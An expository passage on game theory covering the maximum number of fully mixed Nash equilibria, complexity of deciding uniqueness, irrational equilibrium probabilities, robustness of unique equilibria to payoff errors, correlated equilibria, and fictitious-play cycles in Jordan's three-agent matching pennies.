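McKelvey and McLennan (1997) found the maximum number of fully mixed equilibria that a game of a given size can have if all of them are regular, meaning that they move smoothly when the payoffs change slightly. Vidunas (2014), in *Counting derangements and Nash equilibria*, explains this maximum with playing cards. Each agent holds one card fewer than it has actions. A dealer shuffles all the cards together and deals each agent as many as it had before. The maximum is the number of ways to deal the cards so that no agent gets any of its own cards back.

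With 3, 2 and 2 actions, the agents hold 2, 1 and 1 cards. Agent 1 must receive the other agents' cards, and each of them must receive one of agent 1's, which can happen in two ways. The game by Chin and colleagues with two fully mixed equilibria therefore has as many as its size allows. With 4, 2 and 2 actions, agent 1 must give away three cards but the others can receive only two, so the count is zero, as the inequality on supports also implies.

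| Agents | Actions per agent | Most regular fully mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | any equal number | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 44 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,334,961 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 56 |
| 4 | 3 | 297 |

A game can also have equilibria in which some actions are unused. Vidunas shows that three agents with two actions each can have at most nine equilibria: four pure, two fully mixed and three in which only some agents mix. McKelvey and McLennan found games with all nine by generating payoffs at random.

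For almost all payoffs, the table also gives the number of complex solutions to the indifference equations. A solution is an equilibrium only if all its probabilities are real and lie between 0 and 1. If a designer sets some payoffs so that a target for five agents satisfies the equations and picks the rest arbitrarily, there will usually be 43 other solutions. The designer has to ensure that each of these has at least one probability that is not a real number between 0 and 1. The ring game avoids this problem because its equations contain no products and have only one solution.

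### Rivals come in pairs

The theorem that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria is originally Robert Wilson's, from 1971. In the proof that Harsanyi gave two years later, each agent's payoff becomes

(1 − t) × (original payoff) + t × (sum of the logarithms of the agent's own probabilities).

At t = 1, payoffs depend only on the logarithms, and in the only equilibrium every agent plays all its actions with equal probability. For any t above 0, an agent that gave an action zero probability would receive a payoff of minus infinity, so every equilibrium is fully mixed. As t falls to 0, the equilibria form curves that lead to equilibria of the original game.

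In almost all games, exactly one curve ends at each original equilibrium. One of these curves starts at the even mix at t = 1 and leads to a single equilibrium. Each of the others has both ends at t = 0 and joins two equilibria, so the total number of equilibria is odd. Except in special games, a designer who finds one rival to the target can therefore expect at least one more. The designer can use this to check a search that has found exactly one rival, but not to show that there are none.

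The index gives a slightly stronger test. A regular equilibrium has index +1 or −1, depending on the sign of a determinant that describes how the agents' incentives respond to small changes in the probabilities. Since the indices add up to +1, a unique regular equilibrium must have index +1. When each agent has two actions and the equilibrium is fully mixed, the determinant is taken of the matrix with entries −∂f_i/∂x_j. In a ring game it equals minus the product of the slopes, so the index is +1 exactly when that product is negative. Within the ring family, the index is therefore enough to determine whether the equilibrium is unique.

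Outside the family it does not. Let all three targets be 1/2, and start from the ring game with slopes (1, 1, −1), in which agent 3's advantage is −(x_1 − 1/2). Keep the other agents' payoffs and change agent 3's so that its advantage becomes

f_3 = (x_1 − 1/2)(4x_2 − 3).

At x_2 = 1/2 the second factor is −1, so the slopes at the target are the same as before. The target is still an equilibrium with index +1, and still the only fully mixed one. But it is also a strict equilibrium for all three agents to play their first actions, since each would lose 1/2 by switching. In a third equilibrium, agent 1 plays its first action for certain, agent 2 with probability 3/4 and agent 3 with probability 1/2. The strict equilibrium has index +1 and the third has index −1. These two extra equilibria arise because the second factor changes sign at x_2 = 3/4, which cannot be detected from the slopes at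 the target.

In a two-agent game, a fully mixed target can have index +1 without being the only equilibrium only if each agent has at least three actions. *On Sustainable Equilibria* gives an example in which both agents receive 10 if they choose the same one of three actions and nothing otherwise. The equilibrium in which both agents mix evenly over all three actions has index +1, but the game also has three pure equilibria with index +1 and three equilibria with index −1 in which the agents mix over two actions.

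### Any polynomial system can appear in a game

The polynomial systems that arise in games can be as complicated as any others. According to Orzech and Rinard, Bubelis showed in 1979 that every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients) is some agent's equilibrium payoff in a three-agent game with integer payoffs. Some of the probabilities are simple, since agent 3 mixes evenly in these games.

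Datta proved more broadly that for any system of polynomial equations, some three-agent game has a set of fully mixed equilibria with the same shape as the system's set of real solutions, which could be a circle, a surface or a handful of separate points. "Same shape" has a technical meaning here that allows for extra dimensions. Some game in which every agent has two actions also has such a set of equilibria, if there are enough agents.

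For a polynomial of degree d in one unknown, the recipe is explicit and gives two actions to agent 1 and d/2 + 1 actions, rounding d/2 up, to each of agents 2 and 3. Agent 1's possible probabilities in the fully mixed equilibria are exactly the polynomial's roots between 0 and 1. For instance, a polynomial with roots 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives a game with 2, 4 and 4 actions and six fully mixed equilibria, the most that the card count allows. In such a game, a fully mixed target is the only fully mixed equilibrium exactly when the polynomial has no second root between 0 and 1.

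Datta also builds games with a single fully mixed equilibrium whose index is 2, or any other positive whole number. An equilibrium with index 2 is not regular, and it cannot be the only one because the indices of a game's equilibria must add up to 1. The game must therefore have other equilibria in which some action goes unused. These constructions rely on carefully chosen payoffs, so we can infer little from them about typical games. They do show that equilibrium equations are no easier than polynomial equations in general.

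### Deciding whether a second equilibrium exists

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a yes-or-no problem by how the work of answering it grows with the length of the input. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time limited by some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

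Deciding whether a two-agent game has a second equilibrium is NP-complete. Gilboa and Zemel studied this and several related questions in 1989, and Conitzer and Sandholm later showed that such questions remain NP-complete in symmetric games, in which both agents face the same choices and rewards. Writing down a second equilibrium is enough to prove that one exists. If the payoffs are rational, a game with a second equilibrium always has one whose probabilities are fractions of manageable length.

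With three or more agents, another equilibrium's probabilities may be irrational, which makes them harder to write down. The appropriate complexity class is then ∃ℝ, which *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys. This class contains the problems that translate efficiently into asking whether any real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities, such as x² = 2 and x > 0. The question of whether a second equilibrium exists has this form directly, because such an equilibrium is a set of probabilities that differ from the target and leave no agent with a profitable deviation.

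∃ℝ contains NP and is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in far more than polynomial time. Schaefer and colleagues report that nobody has proved NP and ∃ℝ are different, although researchers usually consider it unlikely that they are the same.

Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod proved that deciding whether a game with three or more agents has more than one equilibrium is ∃ℝ-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ. Bilò and Mavronicolas extended the result to other questions, such as whether a game has an equilibrium with a high total payoff. Deciding whether an equilibrium is unique is the complement of deciding whether there is more than one, so it is complete for ∀ℝ, the corresponding class for statements that must hold for all real numbers.

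Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* that the problem stays this hard when three agents play a zero-sum game. Their proof turns a system of polynomial equations into a game.

1. Agent 1 chooses one of the polynomials and a sign, plus or minus. Agents 2 and 3 each choose a variable, so that together they pick out one term of the polynomial.
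2. Agent 1 receives twice that term's coefficient, with the chosen sign, and agents 2 and 3 each lose the coefficient with that sign.
3. The mixes of agents 2 and 3 act as values for the variables, and agent 1's expected payoff from a polynomial is twice its value, with the chosen sign. If every polynomial is zero, agent 1 cannot earn anything, and it can mix evenly over all its choices so that the others cannot either. If some polynomial is not zero, agent 1 can choose it with the right sign and earn a positive amount.
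4. The game therefore has an equilibrium with zero payoffs for everyone exactly when the system has a solution. Berthelsen and Hansen then give each agent an extra action, opting out, with payoffs such that everyone opting out is always an equilibrium. Any other equilibrium must be one of those with zero payoffs.

So one equilibrium of the final game is obvious, but finding out whether it is the only one is as hard as solving the polynomial system. The obvious equilibrium is pure. In another version of the game, agents 2 and 3 have several ways to opt out and must mix evenly over them, but agent 1 still opts out for certain, so neither version shows how hard the question is when the known equilibrium is fully mixed. *Existential Theory of the Reals Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2020) has similar results for games with several steps, even when play can never return to an earlier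 state.

These theorems concern the hardest games of each size, and a designer can choose an easier one. Counting the negative slopes is enough to verify a ring game, even with a thousand agents. The difficulty also depends on the number of unknowns growing. When the numbers of agents and actions are fixed, general procedures for real polynomial systems can test uniqueness in polynomial time, although the time rises steeply with each additional unknown. Checking a game with three agents and two actions each requires only the six cases described earlier and a quadratic equation.

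The hardness matters more for a designer who starts from a large existing game and wants to change it as little as possible. The smallest modification may keep most of the original payoffs, and with them most of the original polynomial system. A search program that has to verify uniqueness for every candidate could have to solve a hard problem at each step. It can avoid this by considering only games with an easily checked structure, but it may miss games that require smaller changes.

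### Whole-number payoffs and irrational probabilities

If a two-agent game has rational payoffs and only one equilibrium, the equilibrium probabilities are rational too. With three agents this is no longer true. Nash and Shapley had an example in 1950, a simplified form of poker for three. The three-agent game by Orzech and Rinard with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 is a smaller one. The agents' advantages from their first actions are

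- f_1 = 2x_2 − x_2x_3 − 1
- f_2 = x_1x_3 − x_1 − 2x_3 + 1
- f_3 = 3x_1x_2 − 1.

Orzech and Rinard rule out the six pure strategies as follows.

- If x_1 = 0, then f_3 = −1 and so x_3 = 0. Then f_2 = 1 and so x_2 = 1. But now f_1 = 1, so agent 1 would switch to its first action.
- If x_1 = 1, then f_2 = −x_3. A positive x_3 would lead to x_2 = 0, which makes f_3 negative and forces x_3 back to 0. With x_3 = 0, agent 3 must not prefer its first action, so x_2 is at most 1/3. That makes f_1 negative, and agent 1 would switch.
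- If x_2 = 0, then f_1 = −1 and so x_1 = 0, which the first case excludes.
- If x_2 = 1, then f_1 = 1 − x_3. Agent 1 has to mix, so x_3 = 1. But then f_2 = −1, and agent 2 would switch.
- If x_3 = 0, then f_2 = 1 − x_1. Agent 2 has to mix, so x_1 = 1, which the second case excludes.
- If x_3 = 1, then f_1 = x_2 − 1. Agent 1 has to mix, so x_2 = 1, which the fourth case excludes.

All three agents therefore mix, and all three advantages are zero. The first equation gives x_2 = 1/(2 − x_3), and the third then gives x_1 = (2 − x_3)/3. Putting the latter into the second equation leaves

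x_3² + 3x_3 − 1 = 0.

One root is about −3.30, which cannot be a probability. The other is (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303, which makes x_1 about 0.566 and x_2 about 0.589. Orzech and Rinard also prove that every game of this size with integer payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using no roots other than square roots.

With four agents, even that guarantee fails. Their four-agent game also has payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and its only equilibrium has probabilities of about 0.529, 0.846, 0.523 and 0.320. Each is a root of a polynomial of degree 6 and cannot be written exactly using whole numbers, arithmetic and roots of any order. The polynomial for agent 4 has a second root between 0 and 1, at about 0.423, but this root does not give another equilibrium because the remaining equations would require agent 3 to play its first action with a probability above 1. In their five-agent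 game, the degree is 26. Agent 5's polynomial has five roots between 0 and 1, but four of them fail because they would put some other agent's probability outside that range.

Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, showed that for every n from 4 upwards, there is an n-agent game with two actions per agent, integer payoffs and a single equilibrium whose probabilities are roots of polynomials with integer coefficients whose degree is the number of derangements of n cards (the orderings that leave no card in its original place), and of none of lower degree. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove the statement, then checked its solution and wrote out the full proof. The proof starts from a ring game with one negative slope and finds the desired game among those close to it. For ten agents, the polynomial for each probability has 1,334,962 coefficients,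 none of them zero.

Agents can hardly play an equilibrium with irrational probabilities exactly. Orzech and Rinard point out that a computer can sample exactly from rational probabilities with integer arithmetic, while known methods for irrational ones need a number of digits that varies from draw to draw. If the agents round the probabilities, they play close to the equilibrium but are no longer exactly indifferent between the actions they randomize over.

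A designer limited to integer payoffs cannot achieve most targets, because an isolated equilibrium of a game with integer payoffs has algebraic probabilities, and almost all real numbers are not algebraic. If each agent has two actions, the designer can still achieve any rational target by multiplying the ring game's payoffs by a common denominator. For the target (0.3, 0.6, 0.8), the second actions can have a payoff of 0 and the first actions the following payoffs.

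| | First action, if the next agent plays its first | First action, if the next agent plays its second |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** (next: agent 2) | 2 | −3 |
| **Agent 2** (next: agent 3) | 1 | −4 |
| **Agent 3** (next: agent 1) | −7 | 3 |

Rounding the payoffs before scaling them can change the equilibria. For example, rounding the original payoffs of 0.4, −0.6, 0.2, −0.8, −0.7 and 0.3 to the nearest whole number gives 0, −1, 0, −1, −1 and 0. No agent then ever gains from playing its first action. The target is no longer an equilibrium, but the joint policy in which all three agents play their second actions is.

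Limiting the size of the payoffs restricts the choice further, because only finitely many games remain. If payoffs can only be 0, 1 or 2, an agent's advantage in a ring game is a whole number between −2 and 2, and each agent's only possible mixed targets are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Orzech and Rinard's three-agent game reaches 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303 with the same payoffs, because its advantages contain products of probabilities. With these products, a designer using coarse payoffs has more targets to choose from, but the sign rule no longer applies, so each new game needs its own proof of uniqueness.

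## How small changes in payoffs affect a unique equilibrium, 1981 to 2009

The payoffs agents face in practice may differ slightly from the ones the designer chose, because the designer rounded them or misjudged how much the agents value some outcomes. Such errors can shift the equilibrium's probabilities slightly away from the target while leaving the equilibrium unique. They can also create additional equilibria. Some shift is unavoidable when the target is stochastic, but it is easy to calculate in simple games. Small enough errors never create additional equilibria in games with two agents, but they sometimes do with three or more.

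### How far the target drifts

Suppose an error adds e to agent i's advantage from its first action in a ring game. Agent i is then indifferent when

g_i(x_{i+1} − t_{i+1}) + e = 0, or x_{i+1} = t_{i+1} − e/g_i.

An error of e in agent i's payoffs does not change that agent's own probability, but it shifts the next agent's by e divided by the slope. In the game with targets (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) and slopes (1, 1, −1), if agent 1's first action pays 0.05 more than intended, agent 2's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.55. With slopes a tenth as large, the same error would lower it to 0.1. A large enough error eliminates the mixed equilibrium. If agent 1's first action pays 0.7 too much with the original slopes, agent 1 always prefers it, and in the only equilibrium agent 1 plays its first action while the others play their second.

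A designer who shrinks the slopes to keep payoffs within a cap therefore makes the target more sensitive to errors. If all payoffs lie between −b and b, an agent's advantage lies between −2b and 2b, so no slope can exceed 4b in size. An error of e then moves the next agent's probability by at least e/(4b), unless that probability reaches 0 or 1 first. The move equals this minimum in matching pennies, where b = 1 and the slopes are 4 and −4.

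According to *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023), only strict equilibria stay exactly where they are under all small changes in payoffs. A stochastic equilibrium is never strict, so some small changes will move it however the game is constructed.

### With two agents, a unique equilibrium stays unique

If a two-agent game has only one equilibrium, so does every game with close enough payoffs. Viossat's *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (2009) credits this result to Jansen's *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (1981) and identifies three ingredients in its proof.

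- **Continuity.** If a sequence of games approaches the original game and their equilibria approach some joint policy, that joint policy is an equilibrium of the original game. When the original has only one equilibrium, all equilibria of close enough games must therefore lie near it.
- **Quasi-strictness.** Jansen proved directly that a unique equilibrium of a two-agent game is quasi-strict. The existence theorem used earlier to show this came later, in Norde's *Bimatrix games have quasi-strict equilibria* (1999).
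- **Linearity.** The equilibria of a two-agent game form a finite number of convex, flat-sided sets.

If the change in payoffs is sufficiently small, every equilibrium of the new game is near the original one by continuity, so every action in the original support still has positive probability. The unused actions were strictly worse in the original game and remain strictly worse in the new one, so they are still unused. Every equilibrium of the new game therefore has the same support as the original and is also quasi-strict.

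Suppose the new game had two equilibria. Because the indifference conditions are linear, every point on the line through the two satisfies them. If we move along this line past one of the equilibria, each point is still an equilibrium until some probability reaches zero or some unused action becomes as good as the used ones. The point where this happens is also an equilibrium, but it has a smaller support or is not quasi-strict, which the previous step ruled out. So the new game has only one equilibrium.

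### With three agents, uniqueness can fail

Viossat uses a counterexample from Eilon Solan to show that this result does not extend to three agents. The counterexample has the following payoffs, where ε is zero or a small positive number.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Payoffs to agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | first | 1, 1, 1 |
| first | first | second | 1, 0, 1 − ε |
| first | second | first | 0, 1, 1 |
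| first | second | second | 1, 1, 0 |
| second | first | first | 1, 1, 0 |
| second | first | second | 0, 1, 1 |
| second | second | first | 1, 0, 1 |
| second | second | second | 0, 0, 0 |

When ε is zero, every agent earns 1 if all three play their first actions. Otherwise, an agent earns 1 if its action differs from that of the agent before it in the ring (agent 3 comes before agent 1) and 0 if the two match. Viossat proves that all three playing their first actions is then the only equilibrium by considering pure and mixed strategies in turn.

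If an agent plays its second action for certain, the next agent plays its first, the one after that plays its second, and the original agent would then want to play its first, a contradiction. Now suppose agent 1 plays its first action for certain. If agent 3 ever played its second action, agent 2 would always play its second, and agent 3 would then always play its first, again a contradiction. So agent 3 always plays its first action, and agent 1 is willing to always play its first only if agent 2 does too. The game is symmetric around the ring, so the same holds for the other agents.

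The remaining possibility is that all three mix. Let y_i be the probability of agent i's *second* action. The indifference conditions are

y_2(1 − y_3) = y_3, y_3(1 − y_1) = y_1 and y_1(1 − y_2) = y_2.

They imply that y_2 is greater than y_3, y_3 is greater than y_1 and y_1 is greater than y_2, which is impossible.

Making ε positive lowers only one payoff, the one agent 3 gets by switching away from the equilibrium. The game then has infinitely many equilibria, in which agents 2 and 3 play their first actions and agent 1 plays its second action with any probability y up to ε/(1 + ε). Agent 1 earns 1 from either action. Agent 2 earns 1 from its first action and 1 − y from its second. Agent 3 earns 1 − y from its first action and (1 − y)(1 − ε) + y from its second, so it has no reason to switch as long as y is no greater than ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, agent 1 can play its second action up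 to about 1% of the time.

Giving agent 3 a stronger reason to comply creates new equilibria. In the original game, agent 3 is indifferent at the equilibrium, so it would switch if agent 1 gave its second action any probability. This reaction rules out mixing by agent 1. Once switching would lower agent 3's payoff, agent 3 keeps complying even when agent 1 mixes a little.

The proof for two agents fails here because the unique equilibrium is not quasi-strict. All three unused actions earn as much as the used ones. Viossat notes that, as far as he knew, it had been an open question whether a unique equilibrium must be quasi-strict. Continuity still holds for any number of agents, so the new equilibria all lie close to the old one. The designer can therefore still predict approximately what the agents will do, but no longer exactly.

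The designer can repair this game by lowering the payoff from switching by ε for all three agents instead of one. The profile in which all three play their first actions is then a strict equilibrium, and the argument above, with minor changes, shows that it is still the only equilibrium. Viossat proves that, with any number of agents, a unique strict equilibrium remains the only equilibrium after any small enough change in the payoffs.

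For any target with unused actions, quasi-strictness is easy to check by comparing the payoffs of the used and unused actions. Deciding whether a given game has a quasi-strict equilibrium at all is much harder. Brandt and Fischer prove in *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria* that this problem is NP-complete for more than two agents.

The equilibrium in Viossat's counterexample is pure, but stochastic targets can have the same weakness. If two more agents play matching pennies alongside the original three, the five-agent game has a unique equilibrium in which two agents mix, and lowering the same payoff as before creates infinitely many other equilibria. A fully mixed target cannot fail for this reason, because it has no unused actions and is therefore quasi-strict.

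### When a fully mixed target is safe

Even with quasi-strictness, the two-agent proof needs linearity, which is lost when the indifference conditions contain products of probabilities. Viossat did not know whether a unique quasi-strict equilibrium always stays unique under small changes. It does not, as a game with six agents and two actions each shows. The agents' advantages from their first actions are

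- f_1 = x_2 − 1/2
- f_2 = −(x_1 − 1/2)(x_3 − 1/2)(x_5 − 1/2)
- f_3 = x_4 − 1/2
- f_4 = x_1 − x_3
- f_5 = x_6 − 1/2
- f_6 = x_1 − x_5.

Agents 3 and 4 force x_3 to equal x_1. If x_3 were larger, agent 4 would play its second action, agent 3 would respond with its second action, and x_3 would be 0, a contradiction. If x_3 were smaller, both would play their first actions and x_3 would be 1, also a contradiction. Agents 5 and 6 force x_5 to equal x_1 in the same way. Agent 2's advantage in every equilibrium is therefore −(x_1 − 1/2)³. If x_1 were above 1/2, agent 2 would play its second action, and so would agent 1, making x_1 = 0. A similar contradiction follows if x_1 is below 1/2. The only equilibrium therefore has all six agents mixing evenly.

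Now raise agent 2's payoff from its first action by 0.005 when agent 1 plays its first action, and lower it by 0.005 when agent 1 plays its second. Agent 2's advantage in equilibrium becomes

−(x_1 − 1/2)³ + 0.01(x_1 − 1/2),

which is zero when x_1 is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Each of these values gives a fully mixed equilibrium, so the game now has three. They are also much further apart than the size of the change would suggest.

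This happens because all the derivatives of agent 2's advantage are zero at the target. To exclude such cases, the designer can check that the matrix of derivatives ∂f_i/∂x_j at the target, whose determinant is used to compute the index, is nonsingular. (If agents have more than two actions, the matrix has a row for each independent indifference condition and a column for each free probability.) The implicit function theorem then guarantees that after a small change in payoffs the indifference conditions still have exactly one solution near the target. Continuity rules out equilibria further away, and quasi-strictness rules out equilibria with other supports. So if a unique equilibrium is quasi-strict and has a nonsingular derivative matrix, it stays unique under small enough changes for any number of agents.

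These two properties are the formal definition of a regular equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games every equilibrium is regular. *Regular equilibrium points of n-person games in normal form* (van Damme, 1981) uses this result to show that in almost all games every equilibrium also has several further stability properties. If a game with randomly drawn payoffs has a unique equilibrium, that equilibrium is therefore almost certainly regular. But a designer doesn't draw payoffs at random, so checking the determinant is still worthwhile. In a ring game the determinant is never zero, because none of the slopes is zero.

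Regularity is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to move continuously and remain locally unique under any small change in payoffs. *Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* studies equilibria with this property and gives an example of one that is not quasi-strict, and therefore not regular. Viossat points out that if all of a game's equilibria have this property, every game close enough to it has the same number of equilibria.

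### How small is small enough?

The derivative test doesn't measure how large an error the target can tolerate. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) defines a more quantitative property for two-agent games. A game has this property for given ε and Δ if, whenever each payoff changes by at most ε, every equilibrium of the new game is within distance Δ of some equilibrium of the original.

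We can derive a guarantee of this kind for ring games with any number of agents. If every payoff may be wrong by up to δ, an agent's advantage may be wrong by up to 2δ, because it is the difference between two payoffs. This error is too small to reverse agent i's preference when x_{i+1} is further than 2δ/|g_i| from its target t_{i+1}. If 2δ/|g_i| is less than both t_{i+1} and 1 − t_{i+1} for every agent i, the sign argument for ring games still works, so every equilibrium has each x_{i+1} within 2δ/|g_i| of its target.

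There is only one such equilibrium if δ is also below |g_i|/(4(n − 1)) for every agent. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest difference between them in any agent's probability. Changing one other agent's probability by at most D changes the error in agent i's advantage by at most 4δD, so changing all n − 1 changes it by at most 4δ(n − 1)D. By agent i's indifference condition, the two values of x_{i+1} then differ by at most 4δ(n − 1)D/|g_i|, which is less than D. Every agent's probability would therefore differ by less than D, which contradicts the definition of D.

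With targets (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) and slopes (1, 1, −1), these conditions require δ to be below 0.1. So all 24 payoffs can be wrong at once by any amount under 0.1, and the game still has exactly one equilibrium. Errors of up to 0.01 move each probability by at most 0.02.

The limit of 0.1 is exact for this game. If the payoff for agent 2's first action is 0.1 too low and the payoff for its second is 0.1 too high, the first action's advantage over the second becomes x_3 − 1. The game then has infinitely many equilibria in which agent 3 always plays its first action, agent 2 plays its first action with probability 0.6, and agent 1 plays its first action with any probability from 0 to 0.3.

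Small modifications can be much less robust to payoff errors. The modification of size 1.62 described earlier gives agent 2 a payoff of −0.01 when all three agents play their first actions. If this payoff is 0.01 instead, all three playing their first actions becomes a strict equilibrium. The fully mixed equilibrium survives, with x_3 at about 0.91 instead of 0.8, and a third appears in which agent 1 mixes evenly, agent 2 plays its first action with probability 0.6 and agent 3 always plays its first. An error can also move the equilibrium a long way while leaving it unique. For example, if agent 2's payoff from its first action is always 0.005 too high, x_3 rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

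The derivative matrix in this game is nonsingular, so the target passes the local test despite its tiny tolerance. Reducing the margin below 0.01 would lower the cost but also shrink the tolerance towards zero. A designer who only minimises cost therefore tends to produce a game like this one, at the edge of the set where the target is unique. To avoid this, the designer has to specify a margin in advance and accept the higher cost.

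### Why a unique correlated equilibrium cannot provide the guarantee

Viossat's main theorem states that if a game with any number of agents has only one *correlated* equilibrium, so does every game with close enough payoffs, and the equilibrium keeps the same support. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so these games would also have only one Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not require a derivative test.

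The theorem works because correlated equilibria restore the ingredients missing from the proof for three agents. A distribution μ over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ μ(a, a_{−i}) [u_i(a, a_{−i}) − u_i(a′, a_{−i})] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' joint actions a_{−i}. These obedience constraints are linear in μ for any number of agents, because μ is a single distribution and not a product of several. Viossat also proves that a unique correlated equilibrium is always a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium.

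A two-agent zero-sum game with a unique Nash equilibrium also has a unique correlated equilibrium, but a general-sum game with a unique Nash equilibrium can have other correlated equilibria. Viossat cites a game by Moulin and Vial in which two agents have three actions each. They earn nothing if they choose the same action, and otherwise one earns 1 and the other 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents mix evenly and expect a payoff of 1. Now suppose a mediator recommends one of the six joint actions in which the agents choose differently, picked uniformly at random. Each agent then expects 3/2 and neither gains by disobeying, so this is also a correlated equilibrium.

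If three or more agents all have the same number of actions m and the target is fully mixed, the designer can never have the guarantee. Under a fully mixed Nash equilibrium, a recommendation gives an agent no information about the others' actions, and the agent is indifferent among all its actions, so every obedience constraint holds with equality. An agent i with m_i actions has m_i(m_i − 1) of these constraints, one for each pair of a recommended action and an alternative.

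Now look for a small change in the distribution that keeps all these equalities. With n agents there are mⁿ probabilities to change. The changes have to satisfy n·m(m − 1) equations for the obedience constraints and one more to keep the total probability at 1. With three agents, the number of probabilities exceeds the number of equations by

m³ − 3m(m − 1) − 1 = (m − 1)³,

which is at least 1. Some nonzero change therefore satisfies all the equations. Since every joint action has positive probability at the target, a small enough step in that direction, or in the opposite one, gives another valid distribution. The target thus lies in the middle of a line segment of correlated equilibria. For two agents the difference is −(m − 1)², so the same counting argument does not produce such a segment.

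| Agents | Actions per agent | Probabilities | Equations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 21 | 1,003 |

Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, extend this conclusion to supports of any size. They prove that a unique correlated equilibrium is either pure or has exactly two agents mixing. Counting probabilities and equations is not enough to prove this when the supports differ greatly in size. Supports of 4, 2 and 2 actions, for example, give 16 probabilities and 17 equations. But regular equilibria must satisfy the inequality on support sizes, which excludes this case. Rudov and colleagues show that whenever the inequality holds and at least three agents mix, there are more probabilities than equations. They then use Viossat's theorem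 to cover games whose equilibria are not regular.

The three-agent ring game with all targets at 1/2 has correlated equilibria other than the target. Suppose a mediator gives each joint action probability (1 + k)/8 if an even number of agents play their second actions and (1 − k)/8 if an odd number do, where k is any number from −1 to 1. Setting k = 0 gives the target. For other values of k, any two of the three actions are independent, but all three together are not. Whichever action an agent is told to play, it still expects the next agent to play each action with probability 1/2. Its payoff depends only on its own action and the next agent's, so it is indifferent between its two actions and has no reason to disobey. Every value of k therefore gives a correlated equilibrium, whatever the slopes.

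These equilibria all give the agents the same expected payoffs as the target, but others can be better for everyone. Suppose the slopes are (1, 1, −1) and the second actions give a payoff of 0, so each agent's expected payoff at the target is 0. In two joint actions, first–second–first and second–first–second, every agent would gain by switching alone. A mediator can exclude these two and choose among the other six with equal probability. If agent 1 is told to play its first action, agent 2 plays its first with probability 2/3, so agent 1's expected payoff is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If agent 1 is told to play its second, agent 2 plays its first with probability only 1/3, so disobeying would give agent 1 an expected payoff of −1/6 instead of 0. The same payoffs apply to the other two agents, so all three strictly prefer to obey, and each has an average payoff of 1/12 instead of 0.

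The agents may not need a mediator. In *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019) consider games in which agents have private information and, with high probability, know that their own payoffs are the intended ones. They call an equilibrium of the intended game strongly robust if every equilibrium of every such game lies close to it. For games with continuous action sets that meet suitable continuity conditions, they prove that an equilibrium is strongly robust exactly when it is the only correlated equilibrium.

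Part of the reasoning also applies to finite games, because private signals can coordinate agents as a mediator would, even if the signals don't affect payoffs. Suppose each agent in the ring game sees a private signal that matches its part of one of the six joint actions. Following these signals is an equilibrium, even though the payoffs are exactly as the designer intended. The designer can rely on the target being the unique equilibrium only if the agents randomize independently.

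## Whether learning agents reach a unique mixed equilibrium, 1993 to today

Agents that learn from experience instead of computing an equilibrium may never reach a mixed equilibrium, even when it is the game's only equilibrium. The average play of two agents with opposed interests usually converges to it, but the average play of three agents can fail to do so even in a very simple game.

### Three agents who each want to mismatch

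*Three Problems in Learning Mixed-Strategy Equilibria* (Jordan, 1993) introduced a three-agent version of matching pennies. Each agent earns 1 if its action differs from the next agent's and 0 otherwise. Agent i's advantage from its first action is 1 − 2x_{i+1}, so this is a ring game with slopes of −2 and targets of 1/2. The product of the slopes is −8, so the only equilibrium has all three agents mixing evenly.

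In each round of fictitious play, every agent treats the frequencies of the others' past actions as their mixed strategies and plays a best response. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, recount that in Jordan's game this process converges to a cycle of six joint actions instead of the equilibrium.

| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who switches next |
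|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | second | second | agent 2 |
| 2 | first | first | second | agent 1 |
| 3 | second | first | second | agent 3 |
| 4 | second | first | first | agent 2 |
| 5 | second | second | first | agent 1 |
| 6 | first | second | first | agent 3 |

An agent switches when the next agent's record, meaning the share of past rounds in which it played its first action, crosses 1/2. Because old rounds still count, this takes longer every time. Let r be the total number of rounds at the start of a stage divided by the total at its end, and let m be the lowest value that an agent's record reaches. By symmetry the highest is 1 − m. An agent keeps the same action for three stages, and its record crosses 1/2 at the end of the first, so

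m = (1 − m)r³ and 1/2 = (1 − m)r.

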